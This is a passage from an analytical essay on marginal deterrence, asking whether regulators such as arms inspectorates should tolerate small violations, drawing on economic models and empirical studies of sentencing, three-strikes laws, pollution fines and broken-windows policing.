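A regulator may have reason to be lenient toward small violations even if nobody learns anything from the enforcement they see. The substitution version of the argument rests on marginal deterrence, the idea that people who will offend anyway have little reason to choose the lesser offence if both carry similar punishments.

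The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria made this point in 1764, and Jeremy Bentham later turned it into the rule that when someone could commit either of two offences, the punishment for the greater should be heavy enough to make them prefer the lesser. The best-known modern version is in Stigler (1974), *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a reprint of a 1970 article. A thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Heavy punishment for the small theft deters some people from stealing at all, but it gives those who steal anyway no reason to steal less.

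Write g₁ and g₂ for the gains from a small and a large violation, and s₁ and s₂ for the expected sanctions. Someone who could commit either prefers the small one when

g₁ − s₁ > g₂ − s₂, which is the same as s₂ − s₁ > g₂ − g₁.

The extra expected sanction for the large violation must exceed the extra gain from it. The regulator can widen the gap between the sanctions by raising s₂ or by lowering s₁, and leniency means lowering s₁.

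As with the Dutch coffee shops, none of this requires secrecy, and people can't respond to a discount they haven't heard of.

Stigler also describes how ordinary enforcement can favour large offences. Suppose each theft carries a 10 per cent chance of conviction. A thief who wants $100,000 could take $5,000 on twenty occasions, with an 88 per cent chance of at least one conviction, or take it all at once, with a 10 per cent chance. The single theft is much more attractive unless the police try harder to solve large thefts, as they usually do.

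### The people leniency draws in

Suppose ten people can each gain 12 from a large violation or 6 from a small one. The regulator can't raise the expected sanction for the large violation above 8. Another ninety people cannot commit the large violation, but each could gain 3 from the small one. A small violation causes harm of 1 and a large one causes harm of H.

| Expected sanction for the small violation | The ten | The ninety | Total harm |
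|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Large violation (worth 4, against 1 for the small one) | Comply | 10 × H |
| 1 | Small violation (worth 5, against 4 for the large one) | Small violation (worth 2) | 100 |

Leniency does less harm only if H is above 10. An intermediate sanction wouldn't solve the problem, because the ten switch only if it is below 2 and the ninety comply only if it is above 3. If the small violation were worth just 1.5 to the ninety, a sanction of 1.8 would make the ten switch and the ninety comply, and the total harm would be 10.

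The break-even point depends on how many other people the small violation tempts. If it tempts 990 instead of ninety, H would have to be above 100 for leniency to be worthwhile. But where a large violation is catastrophic, leniency can be worthwhile even if it tempts many people. If H is 1,000, the regulator could tolerate almost ten thousand newcomers to get the ten to switch.

Leniency prevents large violations in this example only if the ten switch to small ones, and the example assumes that they can commit only one of the two. If they could commit both, they would, because the large violation would still be worth 4 to them and the small one would be worth something too. Leniency would then add ninety small violations and prevent no large ones. A laboratory with one team and one set of equipment may have to choose. But a small violation used as a probe helps an experimenter prepare a large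 one, so punishing the probe less gives the experimenter no reason to give up the large violation. The case for leniency is therefore strongest for people who would be satisfied with the small project, and weakest for those using it as a test.

Leniency may also encourage offenders to stop a small violation from becoming worse. *Optimal Marginal Deterrence and Incentives for Precaution* (Lionel, 2015) models an offence that can cause either a basic or an aggravated harm, where the offender can pay for precautions against the worse outcome. Suppose that precautions cost 1 and cut the chance of aggravated harm from 20 to 5 per cent, and that the expected sanction for aggravated harm is 8. If the expected sanction for basic harm is 5, the gap between the sanctions is 3, so precautions save the offender 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 and aren't worth buying. If the sanction for basic harm is 1, the gap is 7,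 so they save 0.15 × 7 = 1.05 and are barely worth buying. This could matter a good deal for dangerous experiments, where the same forbidden work can be done carefully or carelessly.

### When the same patrol catches both

How much a regulator should vary its sanctions depends on how it detects violations. In *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992), Steven Shavell shows that sanctions may need to rise more steeply with harm when people choose among several harmful acts than when they only decide whether to commit one. This result assumes that enforcement is general, so that every act has the same chance of detection. If the regulator can target particular acts, the best sanctions are the same for all of them.

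Suppose the heaviest possible sanction is 100 and the regulator wants expected sanctions of 1 for a small violation and 8 for a large one. With a separate team of inspectors for each type of violation, it can threaten 100 for both and catch 1 per cent of small violators and 8 per cent of large ones. With a single patrol that catches 8 per cent of all violators, threatening 100 for both would make both expected sanctions 8, so the regulator would have to reduce the sanction for the small violation to 12.5.

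Shavell (1989) reaches a similar conclusion in *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law*. When all enforcement is general, sanctions should be low for slightly harmful acts and extreme only for the worst, whereas when all enforcement is aimed at specific acts, sanctions should generally be extreme for every act.

So a regulator with separate teams for small and large violations can be lenient by hardly looking for small ones. But when the same inspections turn up both kinds, an inspector who visits a laboratory to look for a large forbidden project will also come across small ones, and has to decide whether to tolerate them.

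In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) model people who choose how harmful an act to commit and a regulator who monitors every level of harm at the same rate but can punish each level differently. They conclude that a range of very minor acts should be legal, and that for slightly more harmful acts the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm.

Leniency toward small violations can make large ones less attractive because the regulator can't raise penalties beyond a maximum. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2019), in *Marginal deterrence at work*, explain that to make people choose a less severe act, the regulator has to raise the penalty for the act they would otherwise have chosen and for every worse act. Punishing trivial acts therefore leaves less room to punish severe acts more than moderate ones, and prevents very little harm.

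In the model, a regulator that finds violations hard to detect may have more reason to be lenient toward moderate ones than a regulator that detects them easily. This is surprising because, in Becker's framework, regulators make up for weak detection with heavier penalties. Suppose someone could gain 30 from a severe act, which already carries the maximum penalty of 100, or 18 from a moderate act, which carries a penalty of 35. If the regulator catches 20 per cent of offenders, the severe act is worth 10 after the expected penalty and the moderate act 11. If detection falls to 15 per cent, the severe act is worth 15 and the moderate act only 12.75, so this person switches to the severe act. The regulator can't raise the penalty for the severe act, so to reverse the switch it has to cut the penalty for the moderate one to below 20.

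This argument assumes that the regulator is equally likely to catch small and large violations. Large covert projects often need more people, money and material than small ones, which gives an inspector more to find. If the regulator is already much more likely to catch a large violation, people already have a reason to prefer a small one, and leniency does less to deter large ones.

Legalisation is also harder to reverse than tolerance. Stigler describes an arrangement in which the public keeps a law but gives the enforcement agency too little money to pursue ordinary offences, so the agency concentrates on bigger ones, such as chronic drunkenness or driving at extreme speeds. A legislature can restore the agency's budget more easily than it can rewrite a statute.

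### Why not punish the large violation more?

In the example with a hundred people, the regulator would do better than leniency if it could raise the expected sanction for the large violation from 8 to 11.5. With the sanction for the small one still at 5, the ten would switch to the small violation, the ninety would go on complying, and total harm would be 10. If the regulator could raise the sanctions above 12 for the large violation and 6 for the small one, nobody would offend.

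Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, raise two main objections to leniency. One is that even if the penalty for the greater offence is already as high as it can go, the regulator may be able to watch for that offence more closely. The other, which they credit to Louis Wilde among others, is that a lower penalty for the lesser offence attracts people who would have committed neither, such as the ninety in the example.

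Bond and Hagerty go on to defend leniency in some circumstances. Police forces and tax offices can't hire investigators quickly, so when many people offend at once, each offender is less likely to be caught. The same town can therefore settle into either low or high crime.

Their model has two people and a regulator that can investigate only one of them, using unreliable signals about who has behaved worse. Suppose a severe crime is worth 60 to each person and a moderate one 30, and the maximum penalty is 100. If both people do the same thing, each has a 50 per cent chance of being investigated. If only one commits a crime, that person's chance is 80 per cent for a severe crime and 70 per cent for a moderate one. If one commits a severe crime and the other a moderate one, the moderate offender's chance is only 30 per cent.

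If both crimes carry the maximum penalty, two outcomes are stable. In the first, both people comply. When one complies, the other would face an expected penalty of 80 for a severe crime and 70 for a moderate one, which exceed the gains of 60 and 30. In the second, both commit severe crimes, which Bond and Hagerty call a crime wave. When one commits a severe crime, the other's expected penalties are only 50 and 30, so a severe crime has a net gain of 60 − 50 = 10 and a moderate one 30 − 30 = 0.

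Now suppose the regulator cuts the penalty for the moderate crime to 50. During the crime wave, a moderate crime becomes worth 30 − 15 = 15, which is more than the 10 from a severe crime, so both people end up committing moderate crimes instead of severe ones. If they had been complying, they would continue to comply, because a moderate crime would be worth 30 − 35 = −5.

The same leniency does harm if people value crime slightly more. Suppose a severe crime is worth 75 and a moderate one 37.5. People who had been complying would now gain 37.5 − 35 = 2.5 from the moderate crime, so they would start offending. In a crime wave, people would still gain more from the severe crime, so leniency wouldn't help then either.

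Bond and Hagerty prove that in a crime wave, some degree of leniency always does more good than harm. When crime is low, the maximum penalty for both small and large offences is often better. This counts against tolerance as a way of preventing rare catastrophes, because a regulator facing a rare violation is in the low-crime situation.

Leniency also leaves more offenders free. *Randomization Inference for Before-and-After Studies with Multiple Units* (2024) examines a reform in Uruguay that largely restricted detention before trial to suspects who might flee, obstruct the investigation or endanger society. Courts had often detained repeat offenders for thefts as well as violent crimes. Crime reports rose after the reform, and the study suggests two possible reasons: lesser offences had become less risky, and more offenders were free to commit them. Models of marginal deterrence include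 only the first reason. The second would make tolerance more harmful even if nobody responded to the change in incentives.

### Do real sentences follow the theory?

Crinò and colleagues tested whether American penalties fit the model of Mookherjee and Png. They used records of 8,071 prison inmates, with crimes dating back to 1953, and ranked the crimes using the federal sentencing guidelines. The average sentence was 30 times as long for first-degree murder as for attempted trespass against property. That is consistent with marginal deterrence, but also with almost any idea of justice, and Crinò and colleagues note that ancient legal systems followed the same pattern.

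Their more demanding tests compare states. The model predicts longer sentences where the maximum punishment is higher and where catching criminals is cheaper. Sentences for the same type of crime were about 19 per cent longer in states with the death penalty, a difference of 2.4 years for the average inmate. They were about 8 per cent, or one year, longer where police wages were one standard deviation lower (a typical difference between states).

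The finding on police wages is more interesting, because one might expect the opposite from Becker's framework. But police wages closely follow private wages, so they may partly reflect how rich a state is. Similarly, states with the death penalty may simply have voters who favor long sentences. Crinò and colleagues control for economic and social conditions, and they don't claim either relationship is causal.

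They also report that states with high crime rates in the late 1990s later became harsher on the most severe crimes and more lenient on the least severe. Crime, especially violent crime, then fell further in those states than elsewhere. Marginal deterrence would predict this, although unusually high crime rates often fall back anyway. The main tests concern how states punish, so a regulator can't learn from them whether offenders choose lesser crimes in response.

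### Three strikes

Between 1993 and 1995, 24 American states passed "three strikes" laws. Most of these laws required a life sentence, with no release for at least 25 years, on a third conviction for a serious violent crime. This brought the penalty for a third robbery close to that for murder, so a robber with two convictions might decide that killing a witness carried little extra risk.

Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, looked for this effect in data from all 50 states between 1970 and 1998. They found that the laws were associated with 10 to 12 per cent more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29 per cent more in the long run, with little evidence that the laws reduced other crimes. Homicide was falling across the country at the time, but it fell more slowly in the states with the laws.

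Only a few robbers would need to become killers to produce an effect that large. There were about six homicides for every thousand other violent crimes, so one extra killing per thousand would raise the number of homicides by about 17 per cent.

Even if robbery and murder carried equal sentences, killing a witness would usually increase a robber's expected punishment. Marvell and Moody acknowledge Shavell's point that the police may try harder to solve the more serious crime. In 1997 the police cleared 66 per cent of murders and 26 per cent of reported robberies. If both crimes carried 25 years in prison and every cleared case ended in conviction, the expected sentence would be 16.5 years for the murder and 6.5 for the robbery. Killing would make sense only if the witness was by far the greatest danger to the robber.

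A bigger problem with the result is that courts in most of these states sentenced very few people under the laws, yet homicide appeared to rise relative to other states in almost all of them. Marvell and Moody found little evidence of a link between the details of each state's law and the size of the increase. They suggest that criminals may have wrongly believed the laws would apply to them. Something other than the laws may instead have kept homicide higher in the states that passed them.

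In a study of 188 large cities from 1980 to 2000, Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis also found that three-strikes laws were associated with higher homicide rates. But the two studies cover the same laws, passed at about the same time, so an unmeasured difference between the states could bias both results.

California provides a better test because its courts had sentenced more than 40,000 people under the law by 2000, while no other state had reached 1,000. Any felony could count as the third strike and carried a sentence of at least 25 years to life, so the sentence for a violent crime was often no longer than for a theft. Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, estimated that the law cut offending by 20 per cent among people facing a second strike and 28 per cent among those facing a third. But among people facing a third strike who offended again, the probability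 that the crime was violent rose by 9 percentage points.

Such a rise can happen without anyone switching to violence. Suppose a group commits 70 non-violent crimes and 30 violent ones, and a new law prevents 25 of the non-violent crimes. The violent share rises from 30 to 40 per cent, though the number of violent crimes stays the same. Iyengar recognises this explanation but argues that at least some offenders switched, because robbery and rape became more common relative to other crimes while burglary became less so. Murder also became less common, which Iyengar attributes to the death penalty still making the punishment for murder harsher than for other crimes. That is hard to reconcile with the rise in homicide that Marvell and Moody attribute to the same kind of law.

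The study also makes a more basic mistake about the law, as Roodman (2017) points out in *Deterrence Is De Minimis*. Iyengar compared people who had committed the same crimes in different orders, assuming that a burglary followed by a theft counted as two strikes and a theft followed by a burglary as one. But only serious or violent felonies count as strikes, whatever their order, so both groups had one strike. The comparison therefore can't show how the threat of a third strike affected crime.

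In *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, Helland and Tabarrok compared people with two strikes to people who were tried for a second strikeable offence but convicted of a lesser one. Felony arrests were 17 to 20 per cent lower among those with two strikes. Roodman reanalysed their data and found that the reduction was mostly in drug crimes, with essentially none in the violent and property crimes that make up the national crime rate. The people with two strikes also had fewer past arrests, 7.57 on average against 8.53, so they may already have been less active criminals.

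After reviewing this and other American research, Roodman concludes that longer sentences deter very little crime. Even on a generous reading, making sentences 10 per cent longer reduces crime by about 1 per cent. If offenders respond so weakly, lower penalties for small violations will attract few newcomers, but they will also persuade few determined offenders to do less harm. But someone planning a covert project over several years probably thinks harder about penalties than a typical burglar does, so the three-strikes studies provide only weak evidence about how such a person would respond to leniency.

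### Which threats are cheap to keep?

Leniency makes more sense when the people it lets off are expensive to deter. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, measured something close to this at 1,001 large American industrial plants that discharge wastewater. The Clean Water Act limits what the plants may release, and they have to report their own discharges. Counting the many violations that drew no fine, regulators' fines averaged about $3,100 per violation for frequent violators and about $500 for infrequent ones.

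The economists measured the threat of a fine by the fines that a plant's state had recently imposed on other plants. This separates the effect of fines on a plant from regulators' tendency to fine plants that behave badly. They found that both groups violated less when they could expect heavier fines.

Imposing fines takes staff time, legal work and political goodwill, but a regulator uses these only when someone breaks the rules. Frequent violators had a significant violation in about 13 per cent of months, and infrequent violators in 0.4 per cent, so maintaining the same threat against a frequent violator meant imposing fines about 32 times as often. By the study's estimates, an extra dollar of expected fine prevented only about three times as many violations at a frequent violator, too few to offset that difference. The same extra enforcement effort therefore prevented more than ten times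 as many violations when regulators directed it at infrequent violators.

This strengthens the objection that leniency leads people who would have complied to offend. In the example with a hundred people, an expected sanction of 5 keeps the ninety from offending, so the regulator never has to punish them. If it lowers the sanction to 1, it gives up a threat that took almost no resources to maintain. In 2010 the US Commerce Department's inspector general proposed similar leniency, under which the national fisheries agency would stop penalising first-time and infrequent violators.

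Shimshack and Ward don't recommend any particular level of fines. They say only that being especially lenient with infrequent violators and especially harsh with frequent ones involves a trade-off and may not achieve what regulators want. Their study compares frequent with infrequent violations, which were about equally severe where the authors could check, so it can't show whether fining a plant for a small discharge makes a large one more likely. The plants also reported their own violations, so finding them cost the regulator little. With covert projects, the regulator has to pay for inspections to make its threat believable, including inspections of people who never offend.

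## Does tolerance embolden violators?

The industrial plants that Shimshack and Ward studied violated less when their state had recently fined other plants. If people learn from others' fines, they may also learn from violations that go unpunished. A tolerant regulator could then lose more through new violations than it gains by keeping violators unsure of its reach. Economists, strategists and sociologists have each described a way this could happen, even if violators never find out where or how the regulator looks.

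### A reputation for punishing

In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Reinhard Selten (1974) imagined a chain store with branches in many towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a shop, and the chain either tolerates the rival or starts a price war that costs them both money. Selten found that game theory doesn't support fighting the first few rivals to frighten off the rest, even though that seems like common sense.

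A regulator that deals with twenty experimenters, one after another, has the same problem. Suppose each can commit one small violation, and everyone sees what the regulator did in earlier cases. An experimenter gains 0.5 from a violation if the regulator tolerates it and loses 0.5 if the regulator punishes it. The regulator gains 2 whenever an experimenter complies. It gets nothing if it tolerates a violation and loses 1 if it punishes one, because punishment takes time and money.

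Punishing the twentieth experimenter would lower the regulator's payoff by 1, and there are no later experimenters to deter, so the regulator tolerates the violation. The experimenter expects this and violates. The regulator then has no reason to punish the nineteenth either, since the twentieth will violate whatever happens. The same reasoning applies to each earlier experimenter, so all twenty violate. Selten called this a paradox because it conflicts sharply with how one would expect people to behave.

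*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a little doubt about the regulator's motives is enough to reverse the result. Suppose experimenters think there is a 10 per cent chance that the regulator is a zealot, which would rather punish than tolerate even in the last case. The first seventeen experimenters now comply. If the first one violated anyway, even an ordinary regulator would punish it, because it would lose 1 by punishing but gain 32 by keeping the next sixteen in line. If it tolerated the violation, the other experimenters would know it was not a zealot, and they would all violate.

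Deterrence fails only near the end. The eighteenth experimenter violates, and an ordinary regulator punishes the violation with probability one-third. The total risk of punishment is 40 per cent, because there is also a 10 per cent chance that the regulator is a zealot, who always punishes. The violation's expected payoff is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the regulator punishes it, the estimated chance that the regulator is a zealot rises from 10 to 25 per cent, just enough to make the nineteenth experimenter indifferent between violating and complying.

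Even if experimenters initially put the chance of a zealot at only 1 in 1,000, eleven in a series of twenty comply, and ninety-one in a series of a hundred do. In a companion article, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) explored many of the same questions using more detailed models of firms and markets.

Kreps and Wilson also have a less comforting model, in which a single experimenter keeps coming back and may be a zealot too. Each side then has a reputation to protect, and both may keep fighting at a loss, hoping the other will give up first.

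The chain store gains by looking tough because it wants its rivals to stay away, whereas the Allies wanted the Germans to keep using Enigma and so benefited from appearing unable to read it.

The argument for tolerance is harder to classify, because inaction is supposed to keep experimenters away from large projects. This can work only if a weak regulator can imitate inaction but not punishment. In the chain-store game, an ordinary regulator sees every violation and can pass for a zealot by spending 1 to punish it. In the earlier example with long and short reach, the short-reach regulator detects no small projects, so it can't pass for a long-reach regulator by punishing them. The two look alike only if the long-reach regulator also leaves small projects unpunished.

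Punishing early makes sense when experimenters doubt that the regulator is willing to act, but holding back can make sense when they doubt that it is able to. A tax office that has the evidence but dislikes going to court should punish early, as Kreps and Wilson's result suggests. That result is much less relevant to an inspectorate that may have no way of detecting a hidden laboratory.

The damage to a regulator's reputation also depends on who sees it hold back. In the chain-store game, every later experimenter knows that a violation took place and that the regulator knew about it. If a violation is secret, other experimenters may never hear of it, and the violator can't be sure that the regulator noticed. Tolerating an open violation, such as an unlicensed factory beside a main road, therefore harms the regulator's reputation more.

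### One slice at a time

Violators can also avoid a confrontation by never doing anything large enough to justify one. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, describes a child whose parents have said not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, wades about without going deeper, and then goes a little deeper. Before long the parents are calling out not to swim too far.

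Strategists call these moves salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defines them as a series of small faits accomplis, changes that one side makes before the other can respond. The name goes back at least to the late 1940s. According to the paper, the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten rival parties by getting them to expel more and more of their own members, like slices of salami.

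Schelling's violator starts with a probe. A country stops a convoy or flies over a border, and if it meets resistance, it says the incident was accidental or unauthorised. If nothing happens, it repeats the act on a larger scale and treats the earlier incident as a precedent. An unopposed probe shows the violator how much the other side will tolerate, and also raises that limit. Small violations of a truce can grow this way without any one of them seeming worth a war.

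Suppose each step does lasting harm of 4, and stopping the violator costs the regulator 10. A regulator that judges each step separately will stop none of them, and after ten steps will have allowed harm of 40 that it could have prevented for 10. A regulator that thinks ahead will also count the harm from later steps. Suppose a violator who takes one step has a chance r of going on to take all ten, and otherwise stops at one. Tolerating the first step then leads to average harm of 4 + 36r, which is more than 10 when r is above one-sixth. If the regulator does tolerate the first step, it should stop the violator at the second, which proves that the violator means to continue, with harm of 36 still to come.

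Salami tactics therefore work best against a regulator that forgets earlier steps or can't tell that the same violator took them. A policy of tolerance needs to limit each violator's total as well as the size of each violation, which requires records of past violations. An experimenter may respond by splitting the work among several laboratories with different names.

The total harm from small violations matters most when the harm lasts. Maass lists several conditions that make salami tactics attractive to an expanding state, including damaging retaliation and little chance that the other side will reverse what the state has done. Small diversions of nuclear material can accumulate in a way that speeding trips don't, and ten of them may be enough for a bomb. Even if inspectors take the material back, the experimenter keeps what it learned from using it.

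Tolerance can also mislead violators about where the limit is. Schelling imagines the United States letting the Soviet Union take California, then going to war when it tries to take Texas. The Soviets would have grounds for complaint, because the Americans had practically told them they could have Texas. A regulator that ignores nine violations and punishes the tenth may likewise punish someone who reasonably thought the tenth was allowed. This makes tolerance harder to revoke in practice than in theory.

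Schelling didn't think governments should respond to everything. No country goes to war because a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, and every commitment has some threshold below which it doesn't apply. Salami tactics also fail sometimes, as when the Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time and then went too far. Schelling advised a side that can't draw a precise line to get a reputation for occasionally reacting when it doesn't need to, like "an occasional booby trap placed at random".

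For example, if the violator gains 4 from each small step and loses 30 when the regulator reacts, reacting to one step in five is enough to deter it, because the expected loss of 6 exceeds the gain. The regulator lets most steps pass, but the violator can't count on any given step being tolerated. This resembles the earlier policy of stopping small projects at random. In both cases, the regulator can tolerate many small violations without promising to tolerate the next one. It must still be able to impose a loss of 30, and a violator that survives a reaction learns that the regulator was watching.

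### Safety in numbers

Even if nobody doubts the regulator's resolve, it can punish only a limited number of people at once. Each violator's risk of punishment therefore falls when others violate too, as in Bond and Hagerty's crime waves. The policy analyst Mark Kleiman built an enforcement strategy around this effect. His *When Brute Force Fails* (2005) compares offenders to prey animals that find safety in numbers.

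*Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a Volokh Conspiracy blog post in which Kleiman explains the idea, gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Complying with a rule costs each of them $10, and the penalty for breaking it is $15, but the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each faces an expected penalty of $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both break it. The authorities then announce that if both violate, they will punish Al. Al complies, and Bob complies too because he would now be certain to be punished if he violated. The authorities have stopped both violations without punishing anyone or hiring more staff.

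Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, develop this into a strategy they call dynamic concentration. Suppose a hundred people face the same costs, and the regulator can punish twenty of them each period. If everyone violates, the expected penalty is only $3. The tipping point is thirty violators, where the expected penalty equals the $10 cost of complying. A regulator that chose its targets at random would need the capacity to punish sixty-seven people to get everyone to comply. But with its existing capacity, it can tell twenty people that it will punish them before anybody else if they violate. They comply, which frees the regulator to make the same threat to the next twenty while keeping the first group at the top of its list. By the fifth period, everyone is complying.

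If the regulator warns each group and the group believes the threat, the regulator never has to carry it out. Otherwise, people have to learn their place on the list by experience, and the regulator must punish twenty people per period until they do. Kleiman cites the HOPE probation programme and a drug crackdown in High Point as evidence that officials can run programmes on this principle.

Concentration requires temporary tolerance, since the regulator ignores eighty people it knows are violating in the first period. But the policy works because it is public. Kleiman argues that zero tolerance for everything is never possible with limited resources, and that the authorities should say precisely what they won't tolerate. An arms inspectorate could apply this by announcing that it will pursue every large project it finds, without disclosing how it finds them.

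Small violations may use up a tolerant regulator's capacity or hide the large ones. Suppose an inspectorate can investigate 20 suspicious sites a year, and can't tell beforehand whether a site contains a small project or a large one. If there are 25 such sites, it reaches 80 per cent of them. If tolerance encourages more small projects and the number grows to 200, it reaches 10 per cent, and a large project is far less likely to be investigated. Tolerance would then raise the chance of a large violation, the reverse of premise 4. This doesn't happen if the regulator can recognise small projects with little effort and leave them alone.

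Delaying enforcement also does harm if a market in forbidden goods is growing. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, conclude that when other policies are making illicit trade more profitable, enforcement does more good if it comes before the market has grown.

### Why punishing everyone can backfire

Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, show that prosecuting every violation while violations are still rare can be riskier than warning violators first. They wanted to explain why Norway's pollution authority usually sent violators a warning letter and prosecuted only those who then failed to comply. The law allowed severe penalties, but the authority hardly ever imposed them.

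In their model, the regulator inspects every firm in every period and has a fixed budget for prosecutions. In one example, there are 1,000 firms, complying costs each of them $20,000, and the budget is $100,000. Each dollar the regulator spends prosecuting a firm adds two dollars to that firm's penalty. With ten violators, it can spend $10,000 on each, which makes the penalty equal to the cost of complying, but an eleventh violator would spread the budget thinner and make violating cheaper than complying. Firms expect this period's penalty to match the last one's, so if the number of violators passes ten, every firm violates in the next period.

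Firms also violate by accident, for example when an employee skips a procedure. Suppose each firm trying to comply has a 0.8 per cent chance of doing so in each period. On average eight firms slip up per period, but there is an 18 per cent chance that more than ten do. If the regulator prosecutes every violator, it is more than 95 per cent likely to lose control within fifteen periods.

Now suppose that the regulator sends a warning first and doesn't prosecute firms that put things right. A firm then faces prosecution only if it makes a mistake twice, which has a probability of 0.0064 per cent. The chance that more than ten firms do so in the same period is about 1.7 in 10²¹. Firms don't wait for a warning before complying, because a warned firm must also pay to prove that it now complies.

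Keeping firms compliant is much cheaper than restoring compliance after it is lost. In a version of the example without mistakes, a budget of just over $10,000 is enough to keep all the firms complying, because it makes the threat against any single violator believable. If all of them are already violating, the regulator needs more than $10 million to bring them back into compliance.

Nyborg and Telle's result supports leniency, but it supports tolerance only modestly, because the firms know that the regulator has caught them and they have to stop. Their violations are also accidents, which a letter can correct, whereas a probe is deliberate. In the earlier example with long and short reach, replacing the penalty for a small project with a warning would raise the value of trying one from 1.1 to 1.6. Detecting violations is normally the main difficulty with covert projects, and Nyborg and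 Telle add that warnings may be less useful in such cases.

### Norms and the value of not knowing

Many people obey rules without calculating the penalty, partly because they believe that others obey them too. James Q. Wilson and George Kelling's influential essay *Broken Windows* (1982) argued that visible disorder undermines this kind of compliance. The theory holds that policing minor offences creates a lawful environment and so helps to deter serious ones. The Los Angeles Times' *In New York, major crime complaints fell when cops took a break* (2017) describes it as a mainstay of many urban police departments. If the theory is right, tolerating small violations invites large ones even when violators learn nothing about the regulator's reach.

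The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued in 1968 that norms depend partly on ignorance. People underestimate how often others break the rules, and a society that detected and publicised every violation would destroy that illusion. Suppose 30 out of 100 laboratories quietly ignore a safety rule, while each laboratory believes only about 5 do. A regulator that catches and names all 30 shows that it can catch violators, but it also tells the other 70 that nearly a third of laboratories break the rule.

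Andreas Diekmann, Wojtek Przepiorka and Heiko Rauhut tested part of Popitz's claim in a laboratory. People rolled a die in private and earned money according to the number they reported. Nobody could catch a liar, so fear of punishment did not affect what they reported. People who learned that others had lied were more inclined to lie.

Nyborg and Telle suggest a related reason for not prosecuting everyone. A firm may fear bad publicity more than the fine, but newspapers give each polluter less attention when they have fifty to report on than when they have one. Prosecution therefore brings less shame as it becomes more common.

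Broken windows theory and Popitz's theory conflict less than they seem to, because both imply that people obey a rule less when they can see others breaking it. Ignoring a visible violation, such as graffiti on a station wall, leaves a bad example in place, while publicly punishing a hidden one may create a bad example. Covert projects are hidden, so Popitz's argument applies to them better than the broken windows argument. But his argument mainly concerns people who would comply as long as they thought others did, and an experimenter planning a large forbidden project has probably stopped caring what most people do.

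### What happened when enforcement eased

*Does Proactive Policing Really Increase Major Crime?* (Chalfin, Mitre-Becerril and Williams, 2021) summarises the research on broken-windows policing, which has become less favourable to the practice over time. Most early studies, many using New York data, suggested that arrests for minor offences prevented later felonies. A 2006 reanalysis by Harcourt and Ludwig and many later studies cast doubt on this. Researchers largely agree that more police officers, and more visible ones, reduce serious crime, so the doubt is about whether large numbers of arrests for minor offences reduce it further.

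New York provided an unusual test in the winter of 2014–15, when police officers wrote far fewer summonses and made fewer minor arrests for about seven weeks. They were angry with the mayor over protests against police violence, and in December a gunman had murdered two of their colleagues. *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime* (Sullivan and O'Keeffe, 2017) compared that period with the same weeks a year earlier, allowing for the overall difference between the two years.

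Using weekly records from 76 police precincts, Sullivan and O'Keeffe estimated that criminal summonses fell by 53 per cent, stop-and-frisk searches by 45 per cent and arrests for lesser crimes by 18 per cent. Reports of major crimes, such as burglary, serious assault and grand larceny, fell by between 4 and 6 per cent in most versions of the analysis. In the seven weeks after the slowdown they were about 7 per cent lower than expected. Sullivan and O'Keeffe concluded that aggressive policing of minor offences provokes more serious ones.

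That claim is stronger than the data support. Chalfin and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pair of consecutive winters between 2006 and 2019. The slowdown comparison showed the largest fall in major crime of the twelve, but six of the other eleven also showed statistically significant changes, even though there was no police slowdown in those winters. The method therefore tends to produce false positives.

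Summonses also fell unevenly across the city, by about 80 per cent in some precincts and by only 10 to 20 per cent in others, but major crime fell no further where the police had pulled back most. The fall in major crime was larger inside people's homes than outdoors, though one might expect the opposite if officers had used the time they saved to patrol the streets. In the 2024 version of their study, Chalfin and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence the slowdown changed major crime in either direction.

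Finding no clear change is still useful, because a simple version of the broken-windows theory would predict a rise. But seven weeks may be too short for people to notice that the police have stopped enforcing minor laws, let alone for a norm to weaken. Some studies of other police pullbacks found little effect on public safety, while others found increases in crime or gun violence. The pullbacks had different causes and may have involved different kinds of police work, so these studies don't isolate the effect of leniency toward minor offences.

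*Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2023) followed individual offenders for much longer. Prosecutors in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston, differ in how readily they drop minor non-violent cases, such as petty theft or driving without a valid licence, and the court timetable largely determines which prosecutor gets which case. The study treated this assignment as effectively random and compared similar defendants who got lenient and strict prosecutors, in cases from 2004 to 2018.

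The comparison covers people whose cases prosecutors might have either pursued or dropped, roughly a tenth of the sample. Among them, Agan and colleagues found that dropping the case reduced the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by 29 percentage points, or 53 per cent, and the number of new complaints by 60 per cent. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (2021), found 75 per cent fewer later felony complaints against people whose cases prosecutors had dropped, although the fall in the chance of getting any felony complaint wasn't statistically significant.

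These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that getting away with a small offence emboldens the offender. Agan and colleagues think criminal records explain them. In Massachusetts, even a charge that doesn't lead to a conviction goes on a person's record, where some employers can see it. Someone with a clean record has more to lose from a further offence, and perhaps a better chance of getting a job. Among people without a previous record, dropping the case cut the chance of a new complaint by about 81 per cent. For people who already had one, the estimates were too uncertain to rule out an increase.

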